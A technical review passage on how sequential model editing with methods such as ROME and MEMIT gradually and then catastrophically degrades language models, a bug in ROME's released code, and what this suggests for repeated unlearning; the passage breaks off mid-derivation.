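# Collapse under sequential model editing and what it teaches about sequential unlearning

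## How facts are stored, edited and removed in a language model

Model editing techniques change single facts in a trained language model without retraining it, most often by altering a small part of its weights (the numbers set by training). Machine unlearning techniques remove the influence of chosen training data, such as a private person's details or the text of a copyrighted book, while leaving the model's other abilities intact. People edit models to correct errors and to keep them current. Much of the urgency of unlearning comes from the law. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Negative Preference Optimization* that privacy rules in the EU and California require services to delete personal information on request, and that retraining a large model from scratch for each request costs too much.

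Requests to edit and remove facts keep coming for as long as a model is in use. Long runs of edits can damage a model badly, and researchers have found several causes and remedies, mostly while studying how to insert facts. Whether the remedies also work for long runs of removals depends on how similar the two tasks are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat them as nearly the same task in *Editing as Unlearning*, where unlearning a fact means editing it into a refusal such as "I don't know".

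### A layer as a memory

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It represents each token by a vector, called the hidden state, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts that add to the hidden state. Attention moves information from one token to another, and the feed-forward network, which many papers call the MLP, works on each token separately.

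Feed-forward networks hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to interpret them in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. The network multiplies its input by a first matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In their account, each row of the first matrix acts as a pattern detector, and the matching row of the second makes certain next words more likely. In one example, a detector responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and the matching row makes "while" more likely. To test the idea, they sampled 160 detectors from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for common patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every detector. However, a typical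 input activated hundreds of detectors per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual row, so a fact is unlikely to be stored in a single row.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, defined keys and values differently, and model editors have mostly followed them. They treated the second matrix alone, here called W, as the memory. The key k is the whole vector that enters W, and the value is the product Wk. For example, a model should continue the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They hypothesized that at the last token of the name "Space Needle", the layer forms a key k that stands for the subject. The product Wk then carries properties of the Space Needle, including its city, and attention in higher layers copies this information to the end of the sentence,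 where the model picks the next word. This hypothesis remains in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the layer as a module that makes keys from its input and adds up the corresponding values.

A single matrix W can store many such pairs, as long as Wk is close to v for each one. The pairs depend on the same entries of W, so if the keys of two landmarks point in similar directions, a change to W that moves one landmark's value will also move the other's.

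### Rewriting one fact

Suppose an editor wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris, a counterfactual from Meng and colleagues. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), set the pattern for the locate-then-edit family, which works in four steps.

To choose which layer to edit, Meng and colleagues used a procedure they call causal tracing, which runs the model three times on each prompt. The first run is unmodified and gives the right answer. The second adds noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which lowers the probability of that answer. The third keeps the noise but restores one hidden state to its clean value, and the share of the lost probability that returns measures how much that state matters. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last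 token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention, so their editing method changes a feed-forward matrix in the middle layers. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports "surprising differences" between tracing and editing, so the layer with the strongest trace need not be the best one to edit.

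ROME then computes the key from the vector that enters W at the last token of "Space Needle". This vector varies with the words before the name, so ROME generates 50 short random texts, puts each in front of the name, and averages the resulting vectors.

ROME next searches for a layer output that yields the new answer. With all weights frozen, it replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector and adjusts that vector by gradient descent until the model continues the prompt with "Paris". A second loss term penalises any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after its location changes. The result is the vector v that the layer should return once the weights are edited.

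The last step is to change W so that it returns v for k while disturbing other pairs as little as possible. ROME requires the new pair to hold exactly and finds the smallest disturbance under that condition. Its successor, MEMIT, only fits the new pair as closely as possible, and *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this relaxation as the main difference between the two objectives. The relaxation also allows MEMIT to write many facts in one calculation.

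### The MEMIT objective and its solution

MEMIT comes from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. In the compact notation of Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, the method looks for the weight change Δ that minimises a sum of two errors:

$$\Delta=\arg\min_{\tilde\Delta}\;\big\|(W+\tilde\Delta)K_1-V_1\big\|_F^2+\lambda\,\big\|(W+\tilde\Delta)K_0-V_0\big\|_F^2$$

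The symbols have these meanings:

- W is the feed-forward matrix before the edit, and $\tilde\Delta$ is a candidate change to it.
- K₁ holds the keys of the facts to write, one per column, and V₁ holds the values that the layer should return for them. For the running example each has a single column, the k and v found above.
- K₀ and V₀ hold the keys and values of the knowledge to preserve. The derivation assumes that the unedited matrix already gets these right, so WK₀ = V₀.
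- λ is a positive number that sets how much preservation counts against the new facts.
- The double bars with subscript F and the square denote the sum of the squares of all entries.

The first term is small when the edit works, and the second when the old knowledge survives. Setting the derivative to zero, and using WK₀ = V₀, leaves one linear equation in Δ, whose solution is

$$\Delta=R_1K_1^{\top}\big(\lambda K_0K_0^{\top}+K_1K_1^{\top}\big)^{-1},\qquad R_1=V_1-WK_1$$

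Here ⊤ denotes the transpose and R₁ is the residual, the gap between what the layer should return and what it returns now. Nobody can list every key from a model's training, but the formula uses K₀ only through the product K₀K₀⊤, a table of how strongly the stored keys use each direction. Meng and colleagues estimated this product for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text, and set λ to 15,000.

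For a single fact, let C be λK₀K₀⊤, r the residual, and a the number k⊤C⁻¹k. The layer's output for the Space Needle moves by r·a/(1+a), a fraction of the way to its target. If the stored keys hardly use the direction of k, a is large and nearly the whole edit takes effect, but the more heavily they use it, the smaller a and the edit become. The output for any other key k′ also moves, by r·(k⊤C⁻¹k′)/(1+a), which is zero only if k and k′ do not overlap in the sense that C⁻¹ measures. The edit towards Paris therefore affects other subjects too. Raising λ shrinks a and weakens the edit. In experiments on GPT-J, the model kept more of its original behaviour and took up fewer of the new facts as λ grew, with the best combined score at a λ of roughly 10,000.

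MEMIT also spreads the required shift over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J), starting from the lowest. The first of these six layers makes a sixth of the shift. MEMIT then recomputes the activations, the second layer makes a fifth of what is left, and so on up to the last layer.

### Single, batch and sequential edits

Single and batch edits both start from the original weights. A single edit writes one fact, while a batch edit puts many facts into K₁ and solves once, as Meng and colleagues did with 10,000 facts. Because the formula includes all the new keys, the solution balances them against each other. The requests must not conflict. For example, one batch cannot place the Space Needle in both Paris and Rome.

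In sequential editing each edit starts from the weights that the last one left. At step t the plain MEMIT update for one fact is

$$\Delta_t=r_tk_t^{\top}\big(\lambda K_0K_0^{\top}+k_tk_t^{\top}\big)^{-1},\qquad W_t=W_{t-1}+\Delta_t$$

where r_t is the residual measured on W_{t−1}. The keys of earlier edits appear nowhere in it. If the Space Needle moved to Paris at step 1, nothing in the calculation at step 500 protects that change. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, worked in this regime, drawing samples of 1,000 facts and writing the facts of each sample one at a time. Small batches applied in succession are sequential editing as well. A claim that a method "handles 10,000 edits" therefore means little until one knows whether it wrote them in one solve or in thousands.

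### Removing a fact

Zhang and colleagues define unlearning using a forget set, which contains the examples whose influence must be removed, and a retain set, which contains the rest of the training data. The ideal result is the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. In the running example, the forget set would pair the question "In which city is the Space Needle?" with the answer "Seattle", and the retain set would include questions about every other landmark. Li and colleagues explain that editing specifies a new answer, whereas unlearning only requires that the old one disappear, and that both aim to leave all other answers unchanged.

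Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set. Write π_θ(y|x) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives to answer y after question x. Ordinary training raises log π_θ(y|x), and gradient ascent minimises it:

$$L_{GA}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here 𝔼 denotes the average over the set. This loss has no lower limit, so the method keeps reducing the probability of "Seattle" even after it has become improbable. Researchers usually add a retain loss, −𝔼_retain[log π_θ(y|x)], which is ordinary training on the retain set. The combination is called gradient difference. Another option is to penalise divergence from the original model's predictions on the retain set.

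Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, changes the loss so that the pressure fades:

$$L_{NPO}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\Big[\log\Big(1+\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)\Big]$$

Here π_ref is the model before unlearning and β is a positive constant. NPO's gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer loses probability. With β = 1, once "Seattle" has fallen to a tenth of its original probability, NPO's gradient is about 18% as large as gradient ascent's. Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simple logistic model, that the distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

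Training on a refusal target replaces each true answer in the forget set with "I don't know" and minimises the usual loss, −𝔼_forget[log π_θ(ỹ|x)], where ỹ is the refusal. A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of answers and teaches the model to prefer the refusal to the true answer. Locate-then-edit methods can use the same target. In the third step, the editor searches for a value that makes the model decline to answer, instead of one that makes it say "Paris". A model that declines to answer may still store the fact.

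### How researchers score edits and removals

Most editing results are measured on two datasets. One is CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for ROME. It has 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert, two rephrased prompts and about ten prompts on neighbouring subjects. The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer, such as "Paris", a higher probability than the old one, such as "Seattle". The paraphrase score applies the same test to the rephrased prompts. The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about other subjects with the same old answer, such as Pike Place Market, for which the model still gives "Seattle" a higher probability than "Paris". Before any edit, GPT-J scored 15.2% on efficacy, 17.7% on paraphrase and 83.5% on neighbourhood prompts. After MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts in one batch, the scores were 98.9%, 88.6% and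 73.7%. Other papers call these qualities reliability, generalization and locality (or specificity).

The second dataset, zsRE, consists of questions with true answers, and its scores measure how often the model's top prediction is correct. Meng and colleagues acknowledge in the ROME paper that its test of unrelated facts can miss damage, because it uses random facts while damage tends to affect facts close to the edited one. Gupta and colleagues also found that when they wrote facts into base models as questions and then tested the same facts as sentences to complete, the models failed about 70% of the time.

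Scores from different papers are not always comparable. Liu and colleagues count a CounterFact edit as a success only if the new answer is the model's most probable output, and they apply the same rule to neighbouring subjects. On this stricter measure, an unedited Qwen3-4B scores only 14% to 15% on specificity, so a low specificity score does not necessarily mean that editing damaged the model.

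The usual benchmark for unlearning is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all 200, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). Since the authors do not exist, the model learns about them only from this data, and a model trained without the forgotten authors gives an exact standard of comparison.

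TOFU reports two numbers, model utility and forget quality. Model utility combines the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the true wording, and the truth ratio, all measured on real authors, general world facts and the invented authors outside the forget set. The truth ratio divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded right one, so it can reveal when a model avoids the exact wording but still gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test of whether the unlearned and retrained models produce distinguishable results on the forget set. Zhang and colleagues treat a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Both numbers are needed because a model that answers "I don't know" to everything has in a sense forgotten well but is useless.

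Two more benchmarks date from 2024. RWKU, by Jin, Cao and colleagues, tests the removal of real-world knowledge that a model learned in its original training rather than from a special dataset. MUSE, by Shi, Lee and colleagues, evaluates models in six ways, and it too measures both what the model has lost and what it retains.

Fact-level scores don't measure whether a model can still do ordinary tasks, so researchers add general tests. Gupta and colleagues used four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests: judging sentiment, spotting paraphrases, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Liu and colleagues used MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions across many school and professional subjects, on which random guessing scores about 25%.

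## What collapse under successive edits looks like

Researchers first tested editing methods mostly by making one edit, or one large batch, and then checking the edited facts and a few related ones. Such tests cannot show what happens to a model that somebody corrects every week for a year. Gupta and colleagues therefore applied edits to the same model one after another and tracked whether each new edit worked, whether earlier edits survived, and whether the model could still do ordinary language tasks.

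All three got worse, and with ROME and MEMIT the decline had two phases. Gupta and colleagues call the first phase gradual forgetting, in which the model progressively loses its regular functions as edits accumulate. They use "forgetting" for the loss of skills as well as facts. The second phase, catastrophic forgetting, is abrupt. After a single update, which they call a disabling edit, the model no longer accepts new edits, recalls almost none of the old ones and fails every test task.

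A collapsed model produces gibberish. When Gupta and colleagues gave a collapsed GPT-J the sentence "The Tonight Show with Jay Leno is my favorite show that has aired on", it wrote "CBS" over and over. Given a sentence about the language of Kentucky, it repeated the word "Finnish".

A sudden drop at, say, the 600th edit could have two causes. The method may be unable to write the 600th fact without wrecking the model, in which case that edit would have done the same damage if it had come first. Or the first 599 edits may have weakened the model so much that any further edit would have caused the drop. The two cases call for different remedies, and it took several papers in 2024 to distinguish them.

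### A thousand edits to the same model

Gupta and colleagues edited GPT2-XL and GPT-J with four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts, one fact at a time. No subject appeared twice in a sample, so no edit was meant to overwrite another.

They compared ROME with two other methods. The first was fine-tuning, which trained the layer that ROME edits on each new fact by ordinary gradient descent. They capped how far the weights could move, because without the cap the model degraded immediately. The second was MEND, which uses a separate, pre-trained network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a weight change. About every ten edits, they tested the model on 200 examples from each of four GLUE tasks. They included a few solved examples in the prompt, since these base models could not give correct answers without them.

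MEND failed first. Within 100 edits, it had lost all the earlier ones and the model's scores on the GLUE tasks had fallen to zero. Fine-tuning wrote each new fact successfully but kept only a handful of earlier facts at any time. Gupta and colleagues saw no abrupt collapse with fine-tuning, but performance on the GLUE tasks declined steadily.

ROME did much better than fine-tuning for a while. Almost every new edit succeeded, and the model lost earlier edits far more slowly. But the neighbourhood score fell steadily. Since every edit concerned a different subject, the slow loss of earlier edits also suggested that writing one fact was changing others. In the abrupt phase that followed, the efficacy of new edits fell, the number of lost facts jumped, and the GLUE scores dropped to zero, all at about the same point. That point varied widely, coming after about 100 edits in one sample and about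 1,000 in another. In the longest-lasting GPT-J sample, performance on the GLUE tasks had already declined significantly before this abrupt phase.

The MEMIT experiment extended one of the samples to 2,000 facts and again wrote them one by one into GPT-J. New edits failed somewhat more often than with ROME, but MEMIT lost about a third as many earlier facts, and GPT-J kept its GLUE performance for much longer. The catastrophic phase began after roughly 1,400 edits. In the smaller GPT2-XL it began after about 4,000, but that model's abilities declined unevenly. Long before the catastrophic phase, it could no longer detect paraphrases, and the success rate of new edits did not reveal this loss.

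Gupta and colleagues also measured weight drift, the distance between a layer's current and original weights divided by the number of neurons in the layer. Under ROME, the drift rose in steps, and each step coincided with a jump in lost facts. Under MEMIT, it rose slowly until about the 1,400th edit and then spiked. The researchers proposed that a layer that drifts far enough is no longer compatible with the unedited layers around it. Later work on the causes of the decline has made this idea more precise.

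### Trying the suspect edit first

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a disabling edit needs the edits before it. They took the facts at which ROME had broken the model and wrote each one into a fresh copy as its first edit. The fresh copies broke too. On average, a disabling edit moved the layer's weights by 3.339 × 10⁻⁴ in their normalised measure, and a normal edit moved them by 8.156 × 10⁻⁷. The ratio is a little over 400, which is smaller than the "three orders of magnitude" in their text but still very large for two edits that each change one fact.

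In the same test on MEMIT, the fact at which a sequence had collapsed did no such damage when it was edited first. So a single edit could cause ROME's abrupt collapse, whereas MEMIT's collapse depended on the earlier edits. Gupta and colleagues conjectured that MEMIT was sturdier because it spreads each change over several layers. They concluded that disabling edits were a fundamental limitation of ROME and pointed out that an attacker could use them to break a model.

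Oddly, the disabling edits counted as successes. ROME did write these facts, but the model lost everything else.

### How often one edit is enough

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested how many of CounterFact's records could each break a model with a single edit, using a fresh copy of the model for every record. Running a full set of tasks on every copy would have taken too long, so they used perplexity as a faster test. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of a text, so it is low when the model predicts the text well. They produced 23 versions of each of three models, with perplexities from normal to about 50,000, and found that performance on other tasks fell as perplexity rose. They counted a model as collapsed once its perplexity passed 1,000. Even with this shortcut and only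 50 test sentences, the single-edit experiments took about 43 days on one GPU.

ROME broke GPT-2-XL on 77 records, GPT-J on 85 and Llama2-7b on 21. That is less than 0.4% of the dataset in each case, which helps explain why nobody had noticed, since an average over thousands of edits hides a few dozen failures. In the worst case, GPT-J's perplexity rose from 50 to more than 184,000. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 52% on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, and from 61% to zero on LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage.

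The usual fact-level scores did not reliably predict collapse. When Yang and colleagues edited GPT-2-XL to attribute Apple's program Motion to Microsoft, the edit scored perfectly on locality, but the model's PIQA accuracy dropped to 55%, close to guessing. Another edit, which placed Vanderbilt University in Toronto, scored zero on locality but left the model's perplexity and PIQA accuracy unchanged.

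Yang and colleagues pooled the harmful records into a set of 107 and applied them one after another, then did the same with 107 ordinary records. They tested four methods (ROME, MEMIT, MEND and constrained fine-tuning) on three models. Fine-tuning and MEND performed badly on both sets. ROME and MEMIT handled the ordinary records but led to collapse on the harmful ones, usually within 60 edits. The exception was MEMIT on GPT-2-XL, which avoided collapse, but only 23 of the 107 edits succeeded.

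MEMIT's failures on the hard set complicate the result of the fresh-model test. MEMIT may not have disabling edits in the strict sense, but some facts degrade a model much faster than others. Even with ordinary facts, MEMIT lowered Llama2-7b's accuracy on LAMBADA from 68% to 49% after 107 edits, while ROME barely changed it.

The subjects of the records that broke GPT-2-XL and GPT-J were mostly single, common words at the start of the prompt, as in "France is a part of the" or "Xbox is a product of". For Llama2-7b, they were mostly names that end in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr." Yang and colleagues left the cause for later work, but the pattern in the first two models later helped to explain it.

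### Two keys in one formula

*Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) and *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) traced the problem to ROME's code at about the same time. Both found that the published formula was sound but the released code computed something slightly different.

Write k̄ for the key that ROME averages over random prefixes, and k_u for the key that the same subject produces in the bare prompt, with nothing in front. C is the table K₀K₀⊤ of the stored keys, here without the factor λ. The published update uses k̄ throughout:

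$$\Delta=\frac{(v-W\bar k)\,\bar k^{\top}C^{-1}}{\bar k^{\top}C^{-1}\bar k}$$

The program put k_u in two of the places where k̄ belonged:

$$\Delta_{code}=\frac{(v-Wk_u)\,\bar k^{\top}C^{-1}}{\bar k^{\top}C^{-1}k_u}$$

The harm arises in the denominator. In the published formula, the denominator combines a key with itself, so it is a kind of squared length, always positive and close to zero only if the key is tiny. The program's denominator combines two different vectors. This changes little when the vectors are similar, but when they point in unrelated directions, their product is close to zero, and dividing by it inflates the whole update.

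Yang and colleagues found that in GPT-2-XL the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary facts and 0.04 for the facts that caused collapse, while the numerators differed only by a factor of about two. These averages imply an update roughly 500 times too large, which is close to the factor of 400 that Gupta and colleagues had measured in the weights. The denominator also differed by more than two orders of magnitude in GPT-J and Llama2-7b.

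The formula also explains why a disabling edit looks successful. Multiplying Δ_code by k_u cancels the denominator and leaves exactly v − Wk_u, so the edited layer returns the desired value v for the bare prompt, however large the update is. For any other key k′, the denominator does not cancel. The output moves by (v − Wk_u) times k̄⊤C⁻¹k′ divided by the tiny denominator, so outputs for unrelated subjects change by large amounts.

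The two keys differ greatly for "France" but hardly at all for most subjects because "France" is a single token that can open a prompt. In GPT-style models each token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens, so the first token can draw only on itself. Yang and colleagues found that first tokens in GPT-2-XL have very unusual vectors at the edited layer. These vectors lie on average 0.58 from their common centre, compared with 13.9 for later tokens, so they are nearly alike whatever word they represent. When a prompt opens with "France", k_u is one of these vectors. The random texts used for k̄ move "France" out of the first position, so k̄ is an ordinary key and very different from k_u.

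When Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by putting random text in front of the harmful prompts, the unusual keys became normal. Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b begin every input with a special marker, so no real word ever comes first, and they did not collapse on the facts that broke GPT-2-XL and GPT-J. All three collapsed when Yang and colleagues removed the marker. T5, whose encoder lets every token draw on later tokens too, showed no unusual first-token vectors. The first-token explanation does not cover Llama2-7b's own 21 cases, the names with a full stop at the end, which Yang and colleagues chose not to pursue. The tiny denominators occurred there too, and the repair worked.

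### What the repair fixed

The obvious repair is to use one kind of key everywhere. *Rebuilding ROME* tested r-ROME, which uses the averaged key as the published formula requires, and p-ROME, which uses the bare key. Yang and colleagues independently built the averaged-key version and called it C-ROME. On the facts that had broken GPT-2-XL, the highest perplexity after an edit fell from about 26,000 to 71, compared with 69 for the unedited model.

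With C-ROME the model did not collapse on those few facts, but the edit mostly failed. It succeeded on only 5% of them in GPT-2-XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama2-7b. The same mismatch explains these failures. C-ROME writes the new value at k̄, but a user's bare prompt produces k_u, which barely overlaps with k̄, so the edit has little effect. When Yang and colleagues also put random text in front of the test prompts, success rose to 100%, 100% and 91%, but results on rephrased prompts stayed poor, between 17% and 33%. Anyone who wants to change what the model gives for "France" must therefore either add filler text to every prompt or accept that the edit may not change the output.

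The repair made a large difference to sequential editing. The table gives scores from *Rebuilding ROME* for 5,000 CounterFact facts edited into GPT-J. In the "separate" rows, each fact was edited into a fresh copy of the model, and in the "sequential" rows, all 5,000 were edited into the same copy, one at a time.

| Version | Setting | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
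| Original code | separate | 99.9% | 96.3% | 75.8% |
| Original code | sequential | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% |
| r-ROME | separate | 99.7% | 99.1% | 80.6% |
| r-ROME | sequential | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% |
| p-ROME | separate | 99.9% | 97.0% | 80.0% |
| p-ROME | sequential | 99.9% | 94.1% | 52.6% |

After 5,000 sequential edits, a model edited with the original code scored not far above 50%, which is about what random choice would score. Both repaired versions of the code still wrote nearly every fact into the model, and the model kept its general abilities instead of losing them almost at once. The size of each weight change grew smoothly instead of jumping suddenly.

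In the last column, r-ROME's neighbourhood score was 21 points lower when the same facts went into one model instead of 5,000 separate ones. With p-ROME the loss was 27 points, which left the score close to the 50% expected from random choice. Neither version mixes keys, so the defect in the code cannot account for this. In their subtitle, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli say they resolved collapse, by which they mean the sudden kind. They acknowledge that performance on ordinary tasks still declines and that the updates still grow over long sequences, and they call this an inherent limitation of ROME that they did not overcome.

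### The decline that remained

MEMIT gives cleaner evidence of cumulative collapse, because models collapsed under sequences of its edits even though its formula has no denominator that can come close to zero. A single edit moves the layer's output only part of the way to its target and can never overshoot. No single fact broke a fresh model in the 2024 test, and this limit may be a better explanation than MEMIT's spreading of each edit over several layers.

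Sequential editing also causes collapse in newer models. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) describes a run in which MEMIT wrote 2,000 CounterFact facts into LLaMA3 in 20 rounds of 100. Editing scores and GLUE performance held steady through the early rounds, then fell rapidly after the tenth, almost to zero. So writing facts in batches of 100 does not remove the two-phase pattern that Gupta and colleagues found with single edits.

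The collapse can also go unnoticed. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 sequential edits with several methods and scored the models on MMLU. Three of the five combinations of model and method ended at or near random guessing: MEMIT on Mistral-7B, an aggressive setting of LoRA (a way of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices) on the same model, and AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B. AlphaEdit is a locate-then-edit method that confines its updates to directions the stored knowledge hardly uses. In all three, every edit succeeded and the scores on neighbouring facts looked normal. Anand used the published settings, except that he estimated the key statistics for MEMIT and AlphaEdit from 20,000 text samples instead of 100,000, and some of the damage may come from that. The paper is a single-author preprint, and other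 groups have yet to repeat the result.

Anand's gentler LoRA setting gave a more worrying result. After 1,000 edits, Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score was unchanged at 62.75%, but its accuracy on questions about unedited facts fell from 59% to 47%. Each question came with three documents: one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading. MEMIT, which had lowered the model's MMLU score by about two points, reduced accuracy on these questions to 45%. The test was harsh, since every question came with misleading documents, but it suggests that the gradual phase can be well under way while scores on a standard general test stay the same.

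Newer editing methods have passed the collapse points reported in 2024. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote all 20,877 facts of a CounterFact stream one at a time without a clear decline. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept a model usable through 10,000 single edits, while standard MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits on the same stream.

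The first reports of collapse therefore had two different causes. One was a bug in the original ROME code. Particular facts triggered it, at any point in a sequence of edits, and using consistent keys fixes it. The bug matters for unlearning in a narrow sense. *Rebuilding ROME* points out that researchers have widely used ROME for unlearning, so a removal request handled with the old code could wreck a model at the first attempt. Checking the code is enough to avoid this.

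The cumulative decline is the main reason to worry about repeated removal. It occurs even with correct keys, in both MEMIT and ROME, and with both batched and single edits. It comes from changing the same weights repeatedly, and a locate-then-edit method that rewrites facts into refusals changes them in the same way. For now this is an argument by analogy, because every edit in these experiments gave the model a new answer instead of removing one.

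## Why the damage accumulates, and controls on the size of the change

The bug in ROME's code does not explain the cumulative decline. In 2025 and 2026, several groups proposed causes for the decline, and each based a remedy on the cause it favoured. Most of the proposals involve weight drift, so it helps to work out first how quickly drift can grow.

### How small changes add up

After T edits, the weights differ from the original ones by the sum Δ₁ + … + Δ_T. Drift is the norm of this sum, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Its square splits into two parts:

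$$\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t\Big\|_F^2=\sum_{t}\|\Delta_t\|_F^2+2\sum_{s<t}\langle\Delta_s,\Delta_t\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of two changes' matching entries. The sum is positive when the changes point in similar directions, zero when they are orthogonal, and negative when one partly undoes the other.

Suppose that every change has the same size c. The drift is cT if all the changes point the same way, but only c√T if every pair is orthogonal, because the second sum then vanishes. After 1,000 edits, the drift is 1,000c in the first case and about 32c in the second. After 10,000 edits, it is 10,000c and 100c. An average cosine of only 0.01 between two changes raises the drift after 1,000 edits to about 105c, more than three times the orthogonal figure.

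An edit to a single fact has the form Δ = αβ⊤, where α is a direction in the layer's output and β is a vector computed from the key. The inner product of two such edits is ⟨Δ_s, Δ_t⟩ = (α_s·α_t)(β_s·β_t), so the edits are orthogonal if either their α vectors or their β vectors are orthogonal.

Real edits fall between the two extremes. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* describes a run of 10,000 CounterFact edits in which MEMIT raised the norm of one GPT-J matrix from 105.5 to 5,590 after 2,000 edits and to 20,947 at the end. The original norm is so small by comparison that the later norms nearly equal the drift. From the value at 2,000 edits, growth with the square root of the number of edits would have reached about 12,500, and growth in proportion to the number of edits would have reached about 28,000. Either the changes overlapped or they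 became larger as the sequence went on.

### Overconfident edits and swelling weights

*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., 2025) found that locate-then-edit methods optimize the target value v for too long, which overfits the new fact. Unedited Llama3-8B assigned an average probability of 49% to facts from its original training. After an edit, it assigned the new fact 77% with MEMIT, 75% with AlphaEdit and 99% with EMMET, a version of ROME that can write facts in batches. The researchers suspected that this overfitting was one reason edited models lose their general abilities.

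Their remedy stops the search once the new answer is the most probable next token in every context used in the search. Further steps would raise its probability but could not improve its rank. They tested this early stopping on 10,000 CounterFact facts, written in batches of 100. On Llama3-8B, AlphaEdit's efficacy rose from 73% to 88% and its paraphrase score from 63% to 82%, while MEMIT's efficacy rose from 50% to 66%. Models edited with MEMIT and AlphaEdit also kept their MMLU and GLUE scores for longer, whereas the main gain with EMMET was speed.

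Gupta and colleagues then measured the norms of the edited matrices in Llama3-8B, which rose with every update. After 10,000 edits the norms were about twice their original size with AlphaEdit and more than ten times with MEMIT, while the matrices in the layers before and after had not changed. The model's final hidden state is the sum of the outputs of all its layers, so a few very long vectors can dominate it. In the unedited model, the feed-forward output of layer 8 made up about 1% of the combined length of these vectors. Its share rose to 7% after AlphaEdit and almost 40% after MEMIT, and the edited layers together made up 85% after MEMIT. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking". An edit takes effect partly because the edited layers outweigh the others, and other tasks suffer because they depend on what the other layers contribute.

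To limit the growth, they added a penalty on the squared size of the weight change to MEMIT's objective. The solution is still a single formula:

$$\Delta=R_1K_1^{\top}\big(\lambda K_0K_0^{\top}+K_1K_1^{\top}+\lambda_nI\big)^{-1}$$

Here I is the identity matrix and λ_n sets the strength of the penalty. Plain MEMIT barely penalizes changes along directions in which the stored keys have almost no component, so the weights can grow very large there. The new term penalizes changes in every direction.

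The penalty did more than early stopping. On Llama3-8B it raised MEMIT's efficacy after 10,000 edits from 50% to 86%, and the two remedies together, which Gupta and colleagues call ENCORE, reached 89%. Early stopping still mattered for fluency, because the model's text was as repetitive with the penalty alone as with plain MEMIT, and adding early stopping made it much more varied. With both, the average score on MMLU and GLUE held up through all 10,000 edits. The penalty helped EMMET and AlphaEdit much less than it helped MEMIT.

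### A loop between weights and targets

The penalty limits how far each edit moves the weights, but it does not limit the length of the target vector v that the edit writes. In their February 2026 preprint on norm anchors, Liu and colleagues argue that growth can therefore continue, because weights and targets enlarge each other. For an update that makes the layer return exactly v_n for key k_n and that ignores the statistics of other keys, they derive

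$$\|W_n\|^2=\|W_{n-1}\|^2+\frac{\|v_n\|^2-\|W_{n-1}k_n\|^2}{\|k_n\|^2}$$

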